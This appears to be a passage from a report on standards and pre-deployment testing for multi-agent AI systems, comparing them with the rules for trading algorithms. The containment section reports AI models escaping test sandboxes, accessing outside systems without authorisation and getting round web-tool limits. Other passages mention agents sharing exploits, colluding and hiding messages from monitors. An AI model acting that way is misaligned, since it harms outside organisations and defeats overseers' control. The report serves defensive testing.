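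AIUC-1 focuses more closely on agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. It requires a log of the full chain of agents' actions, a design requirement that is especially useful to testers. Without such a log, the insurer might see that a payment was wrong but not know whether intake or assessment caused it. AIUC-1 also calls for third-party tests, including tests of resistance to attack, invented facts and tool use, but an agent can pass all of these and still misread another agent's message.

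Respondents also cited the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications. Its entries include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents. OWASP also has a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems. In threat modelling, a team maps a system and works out how an attacker could harm it. The insurer's team might follow a claim from form to payment and ask at each handoff what a forged message could achieve. This gives a red team a list of attacks to try but doesn't set a passing score.

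The University of California, Berkeley's *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026) adapts NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework to agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that extending existing frameworks, instead of building a new one, was the most common position among respondents to NIST, including Amazon and Microsoft. This approach saves firms from maintaining two sets of paperwork, but it risks keeping the old framework's unit of analysis. A framework that a firm applies to its own systems will not by itself produce joint tests with another firm's systems.

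| Document or scheme | Status | Design requirements | Test requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlay for multi-agent systems | Planned, voluntary; no draft on the project page in October 2026 | Security controls from SP 800-53 | None yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices for incidents | Voluntary, October 2026 | Technical controls, monitoring and a way to shut agents down | Validate monitors; verify containment after an incident |
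| NIST classification of attacks | Draft, November 2026 | Ways to reduce the harm from attacks | None; a vocabulary for describing attacks |
| MIIT/TC1 standard, as described by ITU | Project under way | General security requirements for agents | Not specified |
| CAICT testbed, as described by ITU | Built | None | Protocol, benchmark, collaboration and security tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Processes for managing AI | No pass mark for a group of agents |
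| AIUC-1 | Private certification | A log of the full chain of actions, among others | Third-party tests, including resistance to attack and use of tools |
| OWASP guides | Voluntary | Measures against listed threats | None; a list of threats to try |

### Whether to standardise now

People who want standards soon argue that firms will not wait for better science before they deploy agents. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST from the think tank CNAS, warns that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall from excessive caution or "advance unchecked" until a serious breach forces a correction. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers, wants NIST to encourage firms to build security into AI systems from the start, which is cheaper than adding it later. If thousands of agents already exchange messages without a reliable way to identify one another,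 adding one will require every owner to change its agents at once.

The case for waiting is that nobody yet measures these systems well. The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a nascent field and says that agents remain hard to evaluate. It wants repeatable ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection. Several respondents also told NIST that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Testers need those records to explain failures.

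A pass mark for reliability would be difficult to meet and to verify. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that researchers at Princeton want critical infrastructure to require reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, well above what they thought agents achieved in early 2026. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000.

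Testing agents separately does not avoid the problem. Each agent in the earlier five-agent chain would have to be right about 99.98% of the time for the whole chain to be right 99.9% of the time. Certifying one agent at that level would take about 15,000 failure-free runs, and certifying all five would still leave the handoffs between them untested.

Testers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Cemri and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly until they had rewritten their definitions. If a standard set a numerical threshold before defining failure, two laboratories could examine the same runs and reach opposite verdicts.

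An economic objection is that once NIST settles on one design for agent identity, other firms will have to build around it, giving the company behind that design a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam consider this a greater danger than one company capturing the process, because the market for agent software is still spread across many kinds of firm. ACT, a trade association for app developers, adds that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small companies.

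A voluntary standard may become mandatory in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it. Pillsbury thinks the initiative may influence procurement and regulators' expectations. If insurers adopt the standard, a repairer might have to follow it to win their business, even though no law requires it.

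The two sides are partly arguing about different requirements. Immature measurement is a strong reason to delay pass marks for groups of agents but a weak reason to delay requirements for logs, separate logins and narrow permissions, which an assessor can check today. The danger of locking in one company's product applies mainly to these design requirements. A standards body can reduce that danger by specifying a result and leaving the technology open. For example, it can require that a firm be able to tell which version of a counterparty's agent it is dealing with.

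A first standard for multi-agent tests could require firms to report which agents they ran together, how many times, in what environment and what they counted as a failure, without setting a minimum score. An insurer comparing two repairers' results could then see that one had tested its agent against 20 different counterparties, while the other had tested its agent only against copies of itself.

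## How financial regulators test interacting trading algorithms

Financial regulators already require firms to test automated systems that will interact with competitors' systems. A trading algorithm is a program that decides, for example, when to buy or sell and at what price. Its owner cannot inspect the algorithms it will trade with, much as the insurer cannot inspect the repairer's agent. The Flash Crash of 2010 shows why regulators worry about these algorithms. The European Union and the United States both have binding rules for them.

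### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings and adds an analysis of more than 15,000 trading accounts.

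At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm aimed each minute to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If volume tripled, it would aim to sell three times as many contracts, even if volume had risen because prices were collapsing.

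High-frequency trading algorithms bought some of the contracts at first. Other firms bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45, the fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their earlier level.

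Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant difference between the crash and the three previous days in how the holdings of 16 high-frequency accounts moved with prices, second by second, which suggests that the algorithms did not malfunction. The relationship did change for slower intermediaries. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell further.

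The fall lasted less than 14 minutes, so the study's statistical test could have missed a small change in behaviour. The data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't establish the role of Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader whom US prosecutors accused in 2015 of manipulating the E-mini market with large sell orders that he quickly cancelled. The official account is not fully independent of the study, because it drew partly on an early version of it.

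A test that compared each high-frequency algorithm with its normal behaviour would probably have found nothing wrong. The sell order was far larger than the other traders could absorb, and the algorithm executing it ignored the price.

### What a trading firm has to test

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which is binding on trading firms in the EU, requires a firm to run a conformance test before it releases a new trading algorithm on an exchange. The test checks that the algorithm processes the exchange's data correctly and works with the exchange's matching logic, the rules for pairing buyers with sellers. The firm must repeat the test if the algorithm or the exchange's system changes materially.

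The firm must also test the algorithm's behaviour in an environment separate from live trading. The algorithm must not act in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and it must keep working in a stressed market. The firm can use its own test environment or one from the exchange or a vendor, but it stays responsible for the testing. The regulation leaves the choice of scenarios largely to the firm and sets no numerical pass mark for behaviour. After testing, someone designated by senior management must authorise the release.

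Before release, the firm sets limits on what the algorithm can do. For example, it might let the algorithm trade one company's shares on one exchange and send at most 100 orders a day. The Commission wants these limits to be cautious even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange.

As part of an annual self-assessment, the firm must stress-test its systems to check that they can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Risk-management staff write a report on the firm's algorithms and controls, internal auditors review it, and senior management must approve it.

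The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Another control disables a strategy after a preset number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

### What the exchange has to check

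*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets the corresponding duties for trading venues (exchanges and similar platforms). A venue must provide facilities for conformance tests and require its members to use them. It gives the results only to the member concerned.

The venue has a weaker role in testing for disorderly trading. Each member must certify that it has tested its algorithm to avoid creating or contributing to disorder, and explain how it did so. The venue must offer a realistic simulation or test symbols (instruments for practice), but members may test elsewhere. The venue does not have to check whether a member's method was adequate or what result it produced, so a false certificate could go unnoticed until the algorithm caused disorder.

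| Test | Who carries it out | What it measures against |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The firm, with the venue's facilities | The venue's technical rules |
| Disorderly trading | The firm, which certifies the test to the venue | Scenarios that the firm considers relevant |
| Firm's stress test | The firm, every year | Twice its peak messages and trading volume of the past six months |
| Venue's stress test | An independent assessor or a separate department of the venue, every year | Surges in messages, unexpected faults and random mixtures of conditions |
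| Trading halts | The venue, before introducing them and periodically afterwards | Whether the halt mechanism works |

The venue must also be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second it has recorded in the past five years. During trading hours, it must have automatic mechanisms to halt or restrict trading. It can also cut off a member and cancel that member's unexecuted orders after a suspension.

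In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block apparent errors and orders above preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule does not require different customers' algorithms to be tested together.

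### What simulations leave out

Britain kept the EU's rules for trading firms when it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms follow them. Most carried out the required conformance tests, and many released algorithms in stages, beginning with small pilot trades. But some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or seemed to cover too few market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal assurances of improvement (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

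Some firms tested their algorithms against data from past periods of market stress. The prices in these tests are realistic, but the recorded traders cannot respond to the new algorithm. If the algorithm sells 1,000 contracts in the simulation, the recorded orders to buy are still there a moment later. In a live market, other firms' algorithms might withdraw those orders or start selling too. A simulation with responsive traders would be better, but like the insurer's stand-ins for a repairer's agent, it would depend on guesses about how the other side behaves.

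An exchange cannot fully test how its members' algorithms will interact. The EU rules require it to make its simulation as realistic as possible, but they don't require members to hand over their algorithms for a joint test. If two members each release a new algorithm on the same morning, both can truthfully certify that they have tested for disorderly trading, although neither has tested against the other's algorithm. Test symbols could help if several members used the same one at the same time, but the rules don't require this.

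Regulators' tests check for disorderly trading, so an algorithm that learns to keep prices high could pass them if trading stayed orderly. Experiments on price collusion need a different measure, such as how far prices rise above the competitive level.

Nordic markets crashed in 2022 even though both EU regulations already applied. The crash prompted the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators to review the controls that firms apply before sending orders. One crash is little evidence of how many others the rules prevented, but it shows that a market can meet detailed testing requirements and still need a way to halt trading.

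### AI agents that trade

ESMA's review led to its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which also covers artificial intelligence. The trading rules do not mention AI, but ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly to include any trade in which a computer automatically determines something about the order, such as its price or timing, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. A language-model agent that sets the price of a share order would therefore very likely fall under the existing testing duties. An agent that only suggests an investment to a human trader would not, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

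ESMA notes that AI trading is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Financial law already requires some of the testing that the AI Act does not, but only for a narrow group of agents. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the requirements concern financial instruments that trade on venues. They would not cover an insurer's agent that negotiates the price of a car repair.

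ESMA is particularly concerned about small changes that add up. If a firm retests an algorithm only when a single adjustment changes its typical order size by more than 5%, ten successive 1% increases would make orders about 10.5% larger without triggering a test. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider or data feed. By the same reasoning, a firm should probably retest a trading agent when a supplier updates the agent's underlying model, even if the firm itself has changed nothing.

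The guidance also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. CMS doubts this is possible for many AI tools. A firm could change one input at a time and record how the agent's orders change, instead of relying on a language model's own explanation.

ESMA is stricter about limits on orders. A trader must not be able to override a "hard block", either directly or by splitting a large order into smaller ones. The same rule would suit the insurer's payment agent. A £10,000 limit should apply to the total paid on a claim, because otherwise the agent could make two payments of £6,000.

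### Whether agent networks could have an exchange's powers

Trading on an exchange is easier to oversee than most networks of AI agents. The exchange receives every order on its own market and can link each one to a member. Orders follow a fixed format, so a computer can check each one's price and size before accepting it. The exchange must by law be able to halt trading, and it can expel a member that breaks its rules. When the insurer's and repairer's agents bargain by email, nobody sees all such negotiations, the messages can contain anything, and no third party can halt the bargaining.

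An online marketplace for car repairs could acquire some of these powers by contract. It could require agents to pass a conformance test, require owners to certify how they tested their agents, and suspend an agent that sends thousands of quotes in a minute. This would work in federated governance but not in open governance, where no operator could impose such terms. The certificates would be more reliable if the marketplace checked a sample of the tests, which EU law does not require exchanges to do.

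A halt needs a clear trigger. The safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading when a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Stop orders are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level, so each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next one. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new price. Kirilenko and colleagues show that prices recovered after the pause, but one crash isn't enough evidence that the pause caused the recovery.

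A repair marketplace could use a similar trigger, such as a 20% jump in the average quote within an hour. But many failures between agents don't show up in a number that can be monitored this way. For example, when agents in the AI Village searched for a mailing list that didn't exist, there was nothing like a price that would have shown the problem.

Stopping agents can also do harm. If a marketplace halts them halfway through a job, a repairer may have ordered parts that the insurer has not yet agreed to pay for. The European Commission requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder. The insurer could run an equivalent test by stopping its agents at different points in a claim and checking whether staff can finish or reverse the work.

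Halting trading in one market may not protect others. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on the day of the Flash Crash, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, even though trading in the E-mini had paused and its price had begun to recover. The SEC then worked with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. AI agents that work across several marketplaces would need similar coordination between operators, or a problem stopped on one platform could continue on another.

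Where there is no marketplace, the rules on access to exchanges offer a more practical model. Some firms let clients send orders through their systems, and the EU requires those firms to apply their own limits to every order, whatever controls the client has. A payment company could do the same for customers' AI assistants by capping how much each can spend and how often. The company would not need to see the negotiation or know how the assistant works, and it could test the cap without the other side's agent.

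## How to test a whole system of agents before deployment

An insurer that owns its intake, assessment and payment agents can test all three together before they handle a real claim. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, covers only systems in which one organisation controls every agent. It divides testing into four stages: simple simulations, tests in a realistic sandbox, a small pilot on real cases, and full deployment with monitoring. Agents that fail can do more harm at each stage, so a firm should explain any result that contradicts an earlier stage before it moves on.

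Reid and colleagues offer a set of techniques and leave each firm to decide how much risk to accept. The firm must make some of these decisions before testing starts, because they affect what the test can detect.

### Drawing the boundary and listing the parts

The insurer first decides what belongs to the system. The three agents do, and the claims manager who approves large payments, the policy database and the bank's payment service might too. If the real bank rejects duplicate payments, a test without that check will make the agents look more dangerous than they are. A sensible rule is to include anything that can change what an agent does next or what happens to its output. According to Reid and colleagues, a simulation has to contain the environment, the agents, the infrastructure that connects them (such as message systems and shared databases) and the controls that restrict them.

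The insurer then makes an inventory of each agent's model version, instructions, memory, tools and permissions, and of every link between agents, including unintended ones. Messages among *n* agents can take *n*(*n* − 1) possible directions, which is six for three agents and 90 for ten. The insurer might intend to use only three of its six: intake to assessment, assessment to payment, and assessment back to intake when an invoice is unreadable. The tester should also try the other three, because a claim can skip assessment if the payment agent accepts a message directly from intake. A claim file that all three agents can edit is another channel, like the data store in the Tampere experiment.

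Reid and colleagues suggest following a typical job through the system to find the places where one agent's failure would spread or block everything else. They also recommend looking for tasks that only one agent can do. In the insurer's system, only the assessment agent reads the policy, so no later agent would notice if it misread the limit. Both kinds of weak point are good places to inject faults later.

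The inventory also specifies what the insurer is testing. Reid and colleagues warn that if a firm rewords a prompt or adds a tool, it is effectively testing a different agent.

### Defining failure and setting pass marks

The insurer should write down the failures it is looking for before it sees any results. It should describe each failure specifically enough for two testers to agree on whether it occurred, such as "the system pays a claim above £5,000 that no manager approved". A description like "the agents coordinate badly" is too vague to score.

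An easy measure can miss the failure that matters. For example, Reid and colleagues describe a test that judges coordination by counting messages that express agreement. Such a test could give a high score to the behaviour that Pitre and colleagues found in failed debates, where agents often agreed too early.

In another of their examples, an electricity company's grid management agent reports that the grid is "stable", and the agent that informs the public takes this to mean that the problem is fully resolved. The word "approved" could cause similar trouble in the insurer's system, since it could mean either that the assessment agent accepted the claim or that a manager authorised the payment.

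Pass marks should reflect how much harm a failure does. The insurer might choose these three:

- No payment above £5,000 goes out without a manager's approval in any test run.
- When the tester injects any other fault, at most 5% of runs end in a wrong result.
- On ordinary claims, the system makes no more errors than the insurer's staff.

### Building the sandbox

The sandbox contains working copies of the agents, a copy of the policy database and an imitation bank. The agents should have the same models, prompts, tools and memory as they will have in use. The test claims can be old ones with the personal details replaced, and invented ones for rare situations. The imitation bank needs to be slow or refuse payments about as often as the real one, because agents tested only with a bank that always pays promptly may handle a refusal badly.

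Simplifying a test makes it cheaper to run but can hide failures. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses correctly from a few tools in a test may choose the wrong one when it has many. Neatly structured inputs can hide an agent's trouble with messy documents. Game-like exercises are a particularly weak guide to real behavior, because an agent that is greedy in a simple game may not be greedy in a real negotiation.

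Adding detail may not solve this. As a simulation becomes more complex, it may look more like the real world in general but become harder to match to one workplace. For example, if the insurer uses a language model to play its customers, the messages might be plausible but much clearer than those its customers write. Comparing the sandbox with last month's records is a partial check. If 12% of real invoices were unreadable but only 2% of those in the sandbox are, the test is too easy.

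### Keeping the test contained

Agents under test can also affect the world outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four tests.

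Anthropic also had trouble establishing which tests had been online. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which included the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A firm can avoid some of this work by trying to reach an outside address from within the sandbox before each test, and not starting the test if the attempt succeeds.

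Testers sometimes leave the internet connection open on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing whether it could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

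These were all hacking exercises with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers more ordinary behaviour, which an insurer may find more relevant to its own tests. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations.

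The insurer's agents could do something similar without any hacking. If the test claims contain real email addresses, the intake agent may write to actual customers about accidents that never happened. The tester should replace every address and account number, and block outside connections in case a real one remains.

A group of agents may be harder to contain than any one of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents posted software exploits on a message board, and other agents then used them. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. A firm that tests its sandbox with one agent at a time could therefore overestimate the sandbox's security. Monitoring the agents' messages helps, but it may miss agents that coordinate through hidden messages, a failure considered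 in the Gradient Institute's 2026 study (Reid and colleagues).

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses an automatic classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

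*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that combined several of these controls. Anthropic had 1,000 agents reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet access and could reach only the Claude model, a shared code repository and a shared database, all through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed each of the team's actions. Anthropic used several layers because it believes no single one is enough to contain a team of agents.

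This arrangement would be fairly easy to copy for three agents. The insurer's gateway could connect them only to the model, the claim file, the policy database, the imitation bank and a mailbox that never sends anything. This setup would not stop the agents from misleading each other through the claim file, but any harm would stay inside the sandbox. The proof was easier to supervise in one respect, because a computer could check each result, whereas a wrong insurance payment can look normal.

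### Starting small and widening the test

The insurer can begin with only the intake and assessment agents, neither of which can spend money. The intake agent passes claims to the assessment agent, and the tester compares the proposed payments with the correct ones. The insurer then adds the payment agent and the imitation bank, followed by the shared claim file. Building the system in stages makes it easier to find the cause of a new failure.

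The next step is to let the agents work for longer without clearing their memories, because some failures take several exchanges to develop. For example, a wrong note about a repairer might do no harm on the first claim but affect the next 50. The tester should also reword the agents' prompts without changing the meaning. If the rewording makes failures much more common, a good result with the original prompts is weak evidence that the system is robust.

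Then the insurer can increase the load, for example from one claim at a time to ten, 100 and 1,000. Some problems appear only above a certain size. Martin reports that when Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A test with ten agents could have missed this problem, which had nothing to do with the agents' judgement.

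Larger teams also need a way to keep track of their work. In Anthropic's first attempts at the Fermat proof, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform solved this by recording which parts still needed a proof. The later team of 1,000 instead used a general-purpose database where agents could claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, even when many of them made changes at once. An insurer should test whether its claim file can also handle simultaneous changes by having two agents edit one claim at the same moment.

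How agents relate to one another matters as well as how many there are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They had more trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. If the insurer changes its sequence of agents into a swarm, it should therefore retest the system from the beginning, even if the agents stay the same.

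The last step is a pilot on real claims. The insurer might process 50 small claims a day and have staff approve every payment. Reid and colleagues warn that this extra supervision can hide coordination problems. For example, an employee might notice that the incident date is missing and type it in before the assessment agent sees the claim. The claim would end well even though the system didn't handle the missing date. The insurer should count each such correction as a failure by the agents. Otherwise, it may remove the supervision because of good results that depended on it.

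### Injecting faults at each handoff

Testers can find rare failures faster through fault injection, which means deliberately adding an error, delay or outage and watching what the system does, than by waiting for them to happen. Reid and colleagues consider this better for exploring rare failures than running a simulation many times under normal conditions. They suggest faults such as ambiguous instructions, contradictory goals, missing information, tools that work only intermittently and a malfunctioning agent.

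One example of such a test uses a manufacturer's supply chain, where one agent forecasts demand and others order materials, plan production and arrange shipping. The tester first gives the forecasting agent the same number in different formats, such as "105K" and "105,000", to find out which ones it misreads. Then the tester plants a single misread figure and adds up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and shipping that follow. Finally, a human manager receives the resulting plans and has to trace the problem to its source. The time this takes is also a useful result, because a system that staff cannot investigate will be hard to correct.

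The insurer could inject three faults, one at a time:

- **A missing field.** The tester removes the incident date from intake's message. The assessment agent should ask for it. If it guesses, the insurer may pay for an accident that happened before the policy began.
- **A false approval.** The tester adds a note to the claim file stating that a manager has approved a £9,000 payment. No manager has. The payment agent should check before it pays.
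- **A delayed reply.** The payment agent pays a claim, but the tester holds back its confirmation for 30 minutes. The assessment agent should check what happened. If it assumes that the payment failed and sends the instruction again, the customer may receive the money twice.

A fault is "caught" if the next agent or an automatic check stops it before anything acts on it. Otherwise, it has "spread". The system has "recovered" if it corrects a fault that has spread and still reaches the right result. The numbers in this table are invented and assume 200 runs for each fault.

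| Fault | Caught | Spread | Recovered after spreading | Wrong final result | Highest rate allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 184 | 16 | 12 | 4 (2%) | 5% | Pass |
| False approval | 150 | 50 | 5 | 45 (22.5%) | 0% | Fail |
| Delayed reply | 120 | 80 | 74 | 6 (3%) | 5% | Pass |

The system caught 92% of the missing fields but only 60% of the delayed replies, so it relied much more on recovery when a reply was late. This matters to the insurer because recovery depends on a later agent or the bank. If the bank stopped rejecting duplicate payments, the results for delayed replies could get much worse even with the same agents.

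Combining the rows would be a mistake because the overall rate of wrong results depends on how many times the tester chose to inject each fault. The rate was about 9% across all 600 runs, but it would have been much lower for the same system if the tester had injected 2,000 missing fields and only 20 false approvals.

The tester also needs runs without faults to count false alarms, because an agent can catch every fault by stopping every claim. Suppose the agents process 200 ordinary claims, stop 14 of them unnecessarily and pay one incorrectly (these numbers are also invented). At 1,000 claims a day, the insurer's staff would have to review about 70 claims that had nothing wrong with them.

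These results show what happens after a fault occurs, but not how often it will occur. If one claim in 500 lacks an incident date and 2% of those end in a wrong result, the fault causes one wrong result in every 25,000 claims. The insurer can use its records to estimate how often claims lack a date, but this estimate is unreliable for false approvals because a fraudster who discovers the weakness can exploit it as often as they like.

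To stop the false approvals, the insurer could have ordinary software refuse any payment above £5,000 unless the staff system contains a matching approval, and prevent agents from writing to that system. This is a stronger fix than telling the payment agent to be more careful. The insurer then has to repeat all the tests. In this invented case, the false approvals no longer succeed, but the extra check delays payment confirmations. The assessment agent therefore sends more repeat instructions, and double payments rise from 6 to 14 in 200 runs, or 7%, which is above the limit. Giving each payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once would solve this, and the insurer would then repeat all the tests to make sure.

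### Comparing the system with a baseline

An error rate is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the agents with a single agent, a human team, the system's earlier performance, and the best possible result if the tester knows it.

Comparing the system with a single agent is especially useful before release. The insurer can give one agent all the tools and the same claims. If that agent does equally well, the three-agent system may be adding handoffs for no benefit, although the insurer might still keep it so that only one of the three can access the bank account. Both versions should use the same model and get a similar amount of computing time. Otherwise, the three-agent system may do better only because it had more time.

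In an Anthropic study described in *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary posted on LessWrong, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, discussed them on a forum and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid. Teams running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while teams running Opus 4.8 found 41. These totals compare two models, so they do not show whether working together helped. To test that, Anthropic compared the coordinated group with independent agents that each examined a different section of code, and plotted the flaws found against the amount of computing used, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

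The Fermat experiment shows how difficult it is to make a fair comparison. The team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, while the earlier project took 11 days with dozens of agents and a researcher directing them. The new team also used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it ran on a different model, and Martin explains that it started with 47 smaller results that the earlier project had already proved. The larger team therefore cannot account for all of the improvement.

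### Deciding on release

The insurer now has to decide whether the results justify using the system. Test results usually need an allowance for differences between the sandbox and real use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the firm has less confidence in its simulation. The insurer's agents paid one of 200 ordinary claims incorrectly, or 0.5%. With a safety factor of four, the insurer would plan for a failure rate of 2%. If its staff get 3% of the same claims wrong, the agents meet the pass mark.

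This method is simple, but it has two weaknesses. The factor is largely a guess, so a firm under pressure to release could choose a small one. The method also fails when a test finds no errors, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. In that case, the firm should start from the highest failure rate that is still plausible after that many runs without an error.

The people who decide whether to deploy the system should not depend on a quick release. Reid and colleagues point out that red teams have the opposite aim from developers with a deadline, and recommend that red teams work independently or have a real incentive to find problems. The insurer could let its claims director decide after hearing from the red team and the developers, much as trading firms must have a designated person authorise a new algorithm.

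Missing a pass mark should normally stop the release. If the system passes, approval can still come with limits. For example, the insurer might release the system for car claims below £2,000 and keep injury claims with its staff. The approval should also list the exact models, prompts and tools that passed, so that everyone knows when the result no longer applies.

### Simulating other organisations' agents

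The test becomes harder when the assessment agent also negotiates with repairers' agents. The insurer can still begin in its own sandbox by simulating those agents. It might build one that is honest, one that never lowers its price, one that replies late and one that submits false invoices. Running them on several models is sensible, because copies of the insurer's own agent may share its assumptions and understand its messages too easily.

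A contest at the AI research conference NeurIPS in 2024 offers a more systematic design. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how contestants built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Concordia is software in which agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a "Game Master" decides what happens. The agents faced five kinds of situation: agreeing on a pub, haggling, forming a state, organising collective action by workers and taking part in a reality show.

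Contestants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers kept the final ones secret. This prevented contestants from designing an agent around the habits of particular partners. The organisers ranked the agents on the secret scenarios, and the top five then played with each other to decide the winner. Contestants submitted only the software around the language model, so nobody could win by paying for a better model.

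The contest also varied how many copies of the tested agent were present. In "resident" scenarios, the copies formed the majority and met a few agents with a different strategy. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority and had to recognise how the others behaved. Some of the other agents were generous to everyone, some were stubborn and some cooperated only under certain conditions. An agent could do well in one role and badly in the other. The insurer's agent would be a visitor on a marketplace full of repairers' agents, but copies of it might be residents if the insurer handled most of the claims there.

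Smith and colleagues found that some agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled significantly in more complex situations where they had to persuade others or enforce a shared rule. The entries date from 2024, so these findings are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The design is still useful, and an insurer could copy it by hiding some of its simulated repairers from its developers until the final test.

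The insurer would need to change the scoring, though. The contest rewarded agents for cooperating in situations designed so that cooperation benefited them all. If the insurer's and repairer's agents cooperate by agreeing on a high price that customers eventually pay through their premiums, a good test should count that as a failure.

### Testing jointly with another organisation

Joint testing replaces the simulated repairers with the real agents. Each firm can run its own agent, without handing over the software, and connect it through a neutral gateway to a shared environment with invented cars, claims and money. The gateway can inject faults by delaying or changing messages, so neither firm has to alter its agent for the test.

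Before the test, the firms need to agree on which versions to test, what counts as a failure, who can see the messages, and whether each agent's memory starts empty in every run. They should also agree on what each will reveal about its agent's internal records, because without those records they may see that a negotiation failed but not why. Either firm should be able to stop the test immediately.

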